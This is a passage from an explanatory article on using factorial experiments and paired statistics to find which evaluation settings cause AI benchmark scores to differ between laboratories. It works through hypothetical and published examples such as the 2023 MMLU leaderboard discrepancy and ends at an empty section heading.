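# Factorial designs for finding which settings make AI benchmark scores differ between laboratories

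## Why two laboratories get different scores and what a factorial experiment can tell them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, used to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Model developers and independent evaluators sometimes publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. A factorial experiment is one way to find out why. The experimenter lists the settings that differ between the two evaluations, runs the model under combinations of those settings, and works out how much of the difference in scores each setting accounts for. Statisticians developed the method for agricultural field trials, and industry adopted it later.

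The differences range from trivial to large. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, lists three published scores for the model Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems: 92.92 from Red Hat AI, 90.36 from NVIDIA and 89.48 from Li Auto. The highest and lowest differ by about one problem. For GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, NVIDIA gives 58.29 and the benchmark owner's leaderboard gives 45.34, a difference of almost 13 points. Gaps this large are probably not typical. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, found that most of the scores developers reported on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, were close to its own.

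When two laboratories' scores differ, the published record seldom explains why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 reported results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and found that 98% omitted at least one detail needed to reproduce the result. Epoch AI notes that the prompt and the temperature are often missing, which makes it difficult to trace a discrepancy to its source.

### The settings behind a score

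Four groups of settings affect a model's score. The largest is the harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools, limits its effort, and extracts and scores its answer. When the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps, people also call the harness a scaffold.

The choice of harness can affect a score more than any other setting. In September 2026, the maintainers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 99.9% with the other harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The first run used maximum reasoning effort and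 the second used high effort, but TNW also reports 96.7% for the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, so the difference in effort can hardly explain the gap.

More mundane parts of the harness also affect scores. Even when the right answer is a single letter, the harness needs a rule for extracting that letter from a page of reasoning. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) argues that, to the extent that a score changes with the extraction rule, it doesn't measure the model.

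The prompt template is the fixed wording and layout used to present each item. Epoch AI compared the templates that four public code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and found that all four differed. Two require the last line to be "Answer:" followed by the letter, while the other two are less strict about the answer's format.

Sampling settings control how a model draws each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely candidates, and top-p removes the least likely ones from the list. The same four libraries have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark's 198 questions are too few to distinguish this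 difference from chance, and scores varied about as much when the implementation was held fixed.

The last group of settings concerns the hardware: which processors (GPUs) run the model, the numerical precision of their arithmetic, and how the serving software spreads the model over several GPUs. Epoch AI describes the effect of spreading the model differently as measurable but small. It found that the biggest source of variation in its tests was the choice of company serving an open model. Some providers returned errors or empty responses, and some cut answers off well before the length limit Epoch AI had requested.

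Epoch AI's impression is that many of these settings seem harmless on their own but add up over the whole chain. Settings can also interact, so that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### Lab A and Lab B

Two hypothetical laboratories test the same model on the same 300 items. Lab A reports a score of 70.0% (210 correct) and Lab B reports 63.0% (189 correct). When they compare their setups, they find that five settings differ.

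| Letter | Setting | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer extraction | Harness |
| B | Prompt template | Prompt template |
| C | Temperature | Sampling settings |
| D | Output token limit | Harness |
| E | GPU and numerical precision | Hardware |

The obvious plan is to change one thing at a time. Lab A would keep its own setup, switch only the extraction rule to Lab B's, note the drop, switch back, and go on to the template. Two of the five settings are enough to show what goes wrong. With temperature, token limit and hardware all as in Lab A, suppose the scores are these:

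| | Lab A's template | Lab B's template |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's extraction | 70 | 70 |
| Lab B's extraction | 68 | 64 |

Switching both settings lowers the score by 6 points, from Lab A's 70 to 64. (Switching the other three as well lowers it to Lab B's 63.) If Lab A starts from 70 and switches one setting at a time, extraction lowers the score by 2 points and the template doesn't change it, so the single switches account for only 2 of the 6 points. If Lab B does the same starting from 64, switching to Lab A's extraction raises the score by 6 points and switching to Lab A's template raises it by 4, which adds up to 10 points, more than the 6-point gap.

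Neither laboratory has made a mistake, and an ordinary mechanism would produce these numbers. Suppose Lab A's extraction rule accepts an answer in any wording, while Lab B's accepts only a last line in a set form, and that only Lab A's template asks for that form. Under the lenient rule, the template makes no difference. Under the strict rule, the model loses 6 correct answers out of 300 when the template asks for the form and 18 when it does not. Twelve of those 18 are lost only when the strict rule is combined with the template that doesn't ask for the form, so Lab A misses them when it changes one setting at a time, and Lab B counts them twice.

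### Factors, main effects and interactions

In a factorial experiment, a factor is a setting that the experimenter varies, and a level is one of the values it takes. Here extraction is a factor with two levels, Lab A's rule and Lab B's. A configuration is a choice of one level for each factor. Two factors with two levels each give four configurations, and all five factors give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

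The main effect of a factor is the average change in score when that factor switches, taken over the levels of the other factors. Write $y_{00}$ for the score with both settings as in Lab A, $y_{10}$ with only the extraction switched, $y_{01}$ with only the template switched, and $y_{11}$ with both switched. Then

$$\text{extraction} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{10}-y_{00})+(y_{11}-y_{01})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-2-6\right] = -4$$

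$$\text{template} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{01}-y_{00})+(y_{11}-y_{10})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0-4\right] = -2$$

Extraction therefore accounts for 4 points and the template for 2, which add up to the 6-point difference between the two corners of the table. The two effects always sum to this difference, because every term except $y_{11}-y_{00}$ cancels when their formulas are added. The split also no longer depends on which laboratory investigates.

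An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The usual measure is half the difference between the first factor's effects at the two levels of the other. Switching extraction lowers the score by 6 points under Lab B's template and by 2 under Lab A's, so the interaction is (−6 − (−2))/2 = −2 points. Because the difference is halved, adding the interaction to the average effect of −4 gives the effect under Lab B's template (−6), and subtracting it gives the effect under Lab A's (−2), as in the table.

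Changing the extraction rule lowers the score by 2 points with one template and 6 with the other, so the average of 4 is wrong for both. If Lab A adopted Lab B's rule and changed nothing else, its score would fall by 2 points, and the main effect would be misleading. In *Complex Experiments*, an early account of the method, the statistician Frank Yates (1935) acknowledged that the idea that effects add is "provisionally imposed by the statistician" and does not come from the data. The main effect is a convention for dividing up a joint change. It works well when interactions are small, but when they are large, the interaction needs to be reported alongside it.

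With more than two factors, the main effects can also add up to slightly more or less than the total change. For three fertilizers, Yates shows that the change from none to all three equals the three main effects plus the three-factor interaction, which is how much the interaction of two factors depends on the third. The interactions between pairs cancel out. By the same algebra, the five main effects add up to the 7-point difference between Lab A and Lab B, apart from any contribution from the interactions among three factors and among all five.

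All this is a claim about causes. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) defines main effects and interactions by comparing the average outcomes that the same units would have under each configuration. A patient or a plot of land usually gets only one treatment combination, so the other outcomes are never observed. This is less of a problem for benchmarks, because the same 300 items can be run under every configuration.

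### Where the method comes from

Experiments that run all combinations of settings date back to at least 1852, when a barley experiment at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, crossed several forms of nitrogen with the presence and absence of other fertilizers. Ronald Fisher, who worked there as a statistician, later developed most of the modern theory. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) recommended giving Nature "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" and called wholly mistaken the view, common among experimenters of the time, that one should ask Nature one question at a time.

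Yates argued for factorial experiments by imagining a dispute much like the one Lab A and Lab B would have. One researcher tests fertilizers on a single variety of a crop, while another compares varieties under a single fertilizer regime. After three years the second researcher announces a better variety, and nobody knows whether the fertilizer results hold for it. The first can reply that the variety trials used a level of manuring that no one now recommends.

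Yates also had real data, from an experiment on peas. These are total yields in pounds over six plots for each treatment:

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 |
| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen adds 47.8 pounds without potash and only 19.6 with it. An experimenter who had tested nitrogen only on land already treated with potash would have thought the response trivial, which Yates calls "a seriously erroneous judgment". The main effects are +33.7 for nitrogen and −23.9 for potash, and their sum, 9.8 pounds, is the gain from applying both rather than neither. In a caution that also applies to benchmarks, Yates notes that the interaction was not statistically significant when measured against the ordinary variation between plots, so the main effects remained the best estimates.

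Factorial experiments also use each run more efficiently. In the two-by-two table, every score is used to estimate both main effects, so each effect compares an average of two runs with an average of two others. Changing one thing at a time takes three configurations, and each effect compares only one run with another. The laboratory would have to run all three configurations twice, for a total of six runs, to match the precision of the four factorial runs, and it would still learn nothing about the interaction. The lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* give both reasons for rejecting the one-at-a-time approach and conclude that it doesn't work.

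Fisher also devised a way to divide variation among its causes. The variance of a set of numbers, a term he introduced in 1918, is their average squared distance from the mean (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018, *A century of variance*). The distances are squared because variances of independent causes add up, unlike standard deviations, which measure the typical spread. If one cause alone gives a standard deviation of 3 points and another gives 4, the two together give 5, not 7, because 9 + 16 = 25. Fisher (1925) described the analysis of variance as separating the variance due to one group of causes from the variance due to others. The four scores 70, 70, 68 and 64 have a mean of 68 and a variance of 6, of which extraction contributes 4, the template 1 and their interaction 1.

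Industrial experimenters had a different problem. They had many factors to test, and each additional two-level factor doubles the number of configurations. In 1945, David Finney introduced fractional designs, which run only a chosen subset of the configurations. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) gave a systematic account of the two-level kind, intended partly for situations where many variables might matter but the experimenter expects that only a few do.

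### Explaining one gap or describing all the variation

A factorial experiment on benchmark settings can explain the gap between two laboratories' scores, or it can measure how much scores vary across all the settings a reasonable evaluator might choose. People easily confuse these purposes. The arithmetic is similar, but the two purposes require different levels of each factor. To explain the 7-point gap between Lab A and Lab B, the experiment needs exactly two levels of each factor, the ones the laboratories actually used. An experiment that measures variation in general needs levels that represent the whole range of reasonable practice, for instance a dozen templates instead of two.

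A setting that strongly affects scores elsewhere contributes nothing to the gap between two laboratories if both use the same value. A setting can also matter for one pair of laboratories but hardly at all among other evaluators. Epoch AI found that GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens of output for a proper run on GPQA-Diamond. The exact limit hardly matters among evaluators who all allow more than enough, but it could explain most of the gap between two laboratories if one of them had set it too low.

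*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, mostly addresses the general question. It divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and repeat runs of the same configuration on the same items. Its results describe how much harnesses matter across the models and harnesses in the study, but they would not identify which settings lowered the score at either of two particular laboratories.

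Whether a set of levels can stand for a wider population is partly a judgment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt wordings and repeat runs as random draws, and temperature, model and scoring method as fixed choices. Averaging over more wordings reduces the error that comes from wording, but averaging at one temperature doesn't show what the score would be at another. The paper also requires the wordings to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring mode the same. By that rule, the two templates in the example are not draws from one population, since one prescribes an answer format and the other doesn't. The template's 2-point effect is therefore specific to those two templates and their extraction rules, and is a poor guide to how much prompt wording matters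 in general.

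## Checks to make before running any experiment

A factorial experiment on all five settings takes 32 × 300 = 9,600 model answers, even if each configuration runs only once. Three checks that take less work should come first. They rely mostly on records the two laboratories already have, and sometimes they are enough to find the cause of the score difference.

### Same items, same model, same metric

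Two scores published under one benchmark's name may come from different sets of items. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because infrastructure issues ruled out the other 23. The largest possible effect of such an omission can be calculated. A model that solved 334 of the 477 problems would score 70.0%. On all 500 it would score 66.8% if it failed every missing problem and 71.4% if it solved them all. When both laboratories have results for each item, it is better to recompute both scores on the items they share.

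Items can also drop out less visibly, when a request to the model fails. In its comparison of companies that serve open models, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Before it reports scores on its public benchmarking hub, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. Both policies are reasonable, but two laboratories that chose differently would get different scores from an unreliable provider.

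The model also needs checking, because an undated name can refer to different versions at different times. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. It warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with reduced numerical precision, bugs in the serving software or errors in the template that formats conversations. The guide recommends trying a few items first and comparing the results with published scores. If the published scores are in dispute, this comparison will catch only large faults.

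The last thing to match is the metric. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on every problem in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt (pass@1). Averaged over the problems, its chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) was 52.9%, and its chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5) was 15.5%. Evaluators use all three metrics, and a table that omits the suffixes can make one agent's scores look like those of three different agents.

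Lab A and Lab B pass this check because both used the same 300 items and model version, made one attempt at each item, and reported the percentage correct.

### Is the gap larger than noise?

A model that answers differently each time will score somewhat differently even when the setup is identical. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores diverged by more than 5%. Its test for divergence does not account for sampling variance, so some of the 94 may be due to chance.

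The usual yardstick is the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. By convention, a gap counts as clear when it is about twice its standard error or more. If all that Lab A and Lab B know is each other's total, they can treat the scores as two independent samples:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{300}+\frac{0.63\times 0.37}{300}}\approx 0.038$$

The standard error is 3.8 points, and the 7-point gap is only 1.8 times as large. On this calculation the result is inconclusive.

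But the samples are not independent, because both laboratories asked the same 300 questions. Suppose they line up their results item by item:

| | Lab B right | Lab B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A right | 177 | 33 |
| Lab A wrong | 12 | 78 |

The 255 items on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap. It comes entirely from the 45 disagreements, 33 in Lab A's favour and 12 in Lab B's, and its standard error is

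$$\frac{1}{300}\sqrt{33+12-\frac{(33-12)^2}{300}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The gap is now 3.2 times its standard error. Another way to see this is to imagine that the two setups were equally good, so that each disagreement was a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 33 to 12 would then turn up about once in 400 tries.

The first calculation gives a larger error because it allows for one laboratory having happened to draw harder questions, which could not have happened here. Pairing removes the shared effect of question difficulty and requires only that the laboratories exchange two lists. Without those lists, the totals of 210 and 189 could reflect anywhere from 21 to 201 disagreements, so the standard error could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.7 points.

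### These items, or items like them

Even the paired standard error measures something slightly different from what the laboratories want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential items similar to them.

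The difference is easiest to see in a model that *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses for benchmark scores. Each item $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ that the model answers it correctly. The items come from a larger population, in which these probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If a laboratory runs $n$ items $k$ times each, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

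where $\mathrm{E}$ stands for the average over the population of items. The first term comes from the luck of which items ended up in the benchmark. The second comes from the model's inconsistency on a given item. Generalized accuracy needs both terms. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so only the second applies, and it shrinks towards zero as the laboratory adds repeat runs. With one run per item, the two terms add up to $\mu(1-\mu)/n$, which is the textbook formula used above for each laboratory's total. That formula is therefore valid for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, and adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

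Tasks with the same average score can have very different mixtures of the two terms. NIST describes two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. The logic task's score would therefore change more between repeat runs, and the table task's score would change more if the questions were replaced.

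Lab A and Lab B want to know why their scores differ on these 300 items. The paired standard error of 2.2 points is too large for this purpose because it also includes the variation from choosing different items. They need a repeat run to estimate the right one. Suppose Lab A reruns its setup and 24 of the 300 items change from right to wrong or the reverse. An item with probability $p_i$ of being answered correctly changes between two runs with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so half of 24, or 12, estimates the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all the items. The standard error of one run on these items is then $\sqrt{12}/300$, or 1.2 points. If Lab B's results vary as much between runs, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{24}/300$, or 1.6 points.

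The correction hardly matters for a 7-point gap, but a 4-point gap would be inconclusive with a standard error of 2.2 and fairly clear with 1.6. But 2.2 would be the right figure if the laboratories wanted to predict the gap on a new set of similar questions.

### How much agents' scores vary between identical runs

The best available measurements of this noise for agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues. They crossed three open models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. One harness, nano-agent, is a minimal one that they wrote. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train that model. The table gives the mean score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points.

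| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two laboratories with one run each would usually see a smaller difference, since they would rarely draw both the best run and the worst. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same configuration differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than about 4 points one time in twenty. Variation between runs may therefore be enough to explain a gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs on this benchmark, but the gap of almost 29 points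 between Devstral-2's scores with the two harnesses is too large to explain this way.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model pick the most likely token every time, but it did not remove the variation, because rounding and batching in the serving software still differ from run to run. Small differences can then grow over a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one pair of runs at temperature 0 had identical output for 93 tokens, then differed trivially in wording. After that, the model searched the code differently in each run and solved the problem in only one.

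These data also support the distinction between the two kinds of accuracy. For a score of 63.5% on 500 problems, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, twice the measured standard deviation of 1.1 points across the ten runs. The formula gives a larger value than the measured one in all twelve configurations, though only barely in one (1.9 against 1.8, for Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature 0).

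### Scoring each other's saved outputs

Once the laboratories know that the gap is real, they can test one of the five settings without calling the model again. Each applies its own answer-extraction rule to the outputs that the other has saved. Suppose they get these percentages:

| | Lab A's rule | Lab B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's outputs | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Lab B's outputs | 69.0 | 63.0 |

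This is a factorial experiment with two factors, the scoring rule and everything that affected the outputs. Lab B's stricter rule lowers the score by 2 points on Lab A's outputs and 6 points on Lab B's, an average of 4. The difference in outputs accounts for the other 3 points of the gap, the average of 1 point under Lab A's rule and 5 under Lab B's. Because both rules are applied to the same text, the changes of 2 and 6 points contain no noise from the model answering differently.

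Suppose that under Lab A's rule, 17 items are right only in Lab A's outputs and 14 only in Lab B's. The remaining gap is 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lab A and Lab B might reasonably stop here if they agree to use the lenient rule. If they need the strict rule, perhaps because another program has to read the answers, they still have to explain a difference of 5 points.

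Re-scoring cannot explain those 5 points. The two sets of outputs come from different templates, temperatures, token limits and hardware, and any one or combination of these could be responsible. The 1-point gap under the lenient rule does not prove that none of the four settings affects the score, since one could raise it and another lower it. If Lab B's token limit cut off some answers before the model reached a conclusion, no extraction rule can recover them.

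The method also works only for scoring done after the model has finished. If a harness prompts the model again whenever it fails to find an answer, the harness applies its extraction rule during the run, so a different rule would have led to different outputs. Epoch AI gives examples of a second language model used after the run and during it. In SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the second model grades finished answers, so a laboratory can replace it afterwards. In tau-bench, it plays the customer in a conversation with the tested model, so replacing it means running the conversation again.

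When the grader is a language model, re-scoring the same outputs can give different scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides the variance of such scores among the tested system, the item, the judge and their combinations. One component arises when a judge is more generous to one system's answers than to another's, and it shrinks only with more judges, not with more items. The paper also notes that noise cannot be estimated from a single run, and uses three. Two laboratories with different judges should grade the same outputs several times with each judge before attributing the gap between their scores to the choice of judge.

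The 45 disagreements in the paired table are also worth reading in full. In 33 of them, only Lab A's answer was scored as correct. If most of Lab B's answers to those questions are right but in the wrong format, the cause is clear before anyone computes an effect.

### What each laboratory must disclose

These checks and the experiment itself depend on records, because nobody can vary a setting without knowing its two levels. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft acknowledges that a statistical analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". Readers therefore need the settings as well as the error bars. The draft recommends that evaluators document their protocol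 settings and consider reporting item-level results alongside the averages, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task in their own work, want the guidance to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

Published results fall far short of this. Evaluation Cards defines a minimum for re-running a result, which for most benchmarks is the temperature and the output token limit. Across 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score, the developers' reports contained none of the basic fields, and the outside evaluators' reports contained 16.6% of them on average. Lab A and Lab B would need to record more than this minimum, because it leaves out hardware.

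Agents need a longer list. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a Harness Card to accompany every agent score. It has seven headings:

- execution, which covers the computing environment and the limits on steps
- tools, including how they are described to the model and how they report errors
- context, or what the model sees and what the harness compresses or retrieves
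- scheduling, such as the rules for retrying
- observability, or what the harness logs
- verification of the model's work
- governance, which covers permissions and human approval.

A card like this narrows the search, but two cards will often differ under several headings at once, and comparing them doesn't reveal which difference affected the score. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, the appendix lists a limit of 500 tool calls per run for nano-agent and only 100 for R2E-Gym. Because the harnesses had different budgets, we can't attribute the 29-point gap between them for Devstral-2 to the design of their tools or prompts alone.

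For the steps that follow, each laboratory should give the other these records:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Item identifiers and the result of every attempt, including errors and exclusions | Matching the items and the paired noise check |
| Full inputs, outputs and any judge's logs | Re-scoring and reading the disagreements |
| Model version, provider, and hardware and precision where known | Confirming the model and setting the levels of the hardware factor |
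| Exact prompt template, with any standing instructions to the model | Levels of the template factor |
| Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and output token limit | Levels of the sampling and limit factors |
| Harness code version and, for agents, a Harness Card | Levels of the harness factors |
| Settings tried earlier, and the items used to try them | Finding out whether anyone tuned a setup on the test items |

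The last record is easy to overlook. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting results on another, and calls using the same items for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If Lab A had chosen its template because that template scored highest on these 300 items, it would have an advantage in a factorial experiment on the same items, and part of that advantage would probably disappear on new ones.

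The laboratories should also check that the settings they requested took effect. When Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS through the intermediary OpenRouter, one provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning effort, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An experimenter who trusted the configuration file would have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference.

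## Making factors of the harness and the prompt template

After exchanging records, the laboratories have a list of differences between their setups. To test a difference, they have to turn it into a factor. This is easy for temperature, which is a single number, but harder for the harness, because swapping harnesses changes a bundle of settings at once.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard hosted by Princeton University, includes CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce the results of research papers. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists two scores for that Anthropic model, 33.33% with a general-purpose harness and 42.22% with CORE-Agent, a harness written for this benchmark. The page *Claude Code* lists a third score for the model, 77.78% with Anthropic's own coding harness. The same model solved 15, 19 or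 35 of the 45 tasks, depending on the harness. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and control logic, and the three scores aren't enough to determine which of these mattered.

Even a controlled experiment can fail to separate the effects of a harness's parts. Zhang and colleagues compared a minimal harness with an improved one that compressed the context, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. GLM-5.1's score on 100 coding tasks rose from 52.5% to 56.5%. That increase is a fair estimate of the combined effect of the three changes on this model, but any one of them could have produced it.

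### Scoring method, answer extraction and worked examples

A harness can score a multiple-choice question in two ways. It can have the model write an answer and compare the text with the answer key. Or it can compute the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and mark the question correct if the right answer has the highest probability. In this second method, called likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, so it can't lose a point for putting its answer in the wrong format.

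In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and related traits. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changing only the scoring method moved one model's score by up to 46.8 points. They argue that the two methods measure different things, because one scores what the model writes and the other scores its preference among fixed options.

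When the model does write an answer, the harness has to find it in the text, which can go wrong. In Hugging Face's discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user reported that the model Mistral 7B correctly answered "10" to a question from the reading benchmark DROP, then went on to write a new passage about a basketball team. The harness scored the entire text instead of the "10". Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, replied that it had found other problems in the DROP scoring.

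Extraction failures can also look like effects of the template. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the extraction rule failed more often when the template asked the model to reason step by step. It extracted only 88% of the answers on one benchmark and 91% on another, so part of any drop in score under this template comes from the extraction rule. Lab A and Lab B have the same kind of interaction between template and extraction rule.

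Many harnesses also place a few worked examples before each question to show the model what an answer should look like. The number, choice and order of these examples are separate settings. The examples can also leak answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report that the worked examples in an official harness for tau-bench included actual tasks from the benchmark. They discovered this from the logs after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

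### The MMLU disagreement of 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then its top model, scored much lower there on MMLU than in its developers' own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The leaderboard used a software package from the research group EleutherAI, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares these two implementations and a third one, from Stanford's HELM package, on eight models. Five of them are enough to show the pattern (scores in percent):

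| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts were nearly identical, except that EleutherAI's version left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring methods differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters A to D. HELM took the model's most likely next token from its whole vocabulary, so a model got no credit if that token was some other word. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

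Scores from the original code and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models. LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower with EleutherAI's code than with the original, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7.1 points higher, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. The ranking also changed, with LLaMA-65B leading Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code and trailing it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's.

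The discrepancy probably came from scoring full answers, but the prompts differed too. Two more runs would have separated the causes, one with EleutherAI's prompt and the original scoring, and one with the original prompt and EleutherAI's scoring. Instead, volunteers rewrote EleutherAI's code to match the original, which removed the discrepancy without measuring how much the prompt and the scoring had each contributed. That was sensible for a leaderboard that needed comparable numbers.

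Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting. In response, it published results with simple, standardized prompts, along with every raw prompt and prediction. Hugging Face has since archived its leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

### Three packages at one nominal configuration

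A more recent comparison suggests that matching the settings in a configuration file isn't enough. Li and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages: EleutherAI's, HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. They gave all three the same nominal configuration, with no random sampling, no worked examples, 300 items, and the same numerical precision and random seed.

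| Benchmark | EleutherAI | HELM | Inspect AI | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | not included | 91.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 |

Li and colleagues do not attribute these spreads to any one setting, because several changed together. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's package computes the likelihood of the benchmark's own answer texts, HELM ranks the answers after joining them to the question, and Inspect AI shows lettered options and compares the likelihoods of the letters. The packages also put different text around the question and format the conversation differently. Separating these causes would require editing the task definitions in all three packages.

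Each package also drew its own sample of 300 items, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference on TruthfulQA. If two packages had drawn entirely separate random samples from the same pool, the standard error of the difference between 46.0% and 67.7% would be about 4 points, and the actual difference is more than five times that.

A laboratory that wants to know which setting is responsible should therefore build both versions of each part into one harness and switch between them there, rather than use "package" as its factor. Li and colleagues did this in their main experiment, a grid of 612 cells run with their own harness, which let them isolate the effect of the scoring method.

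### What agents add

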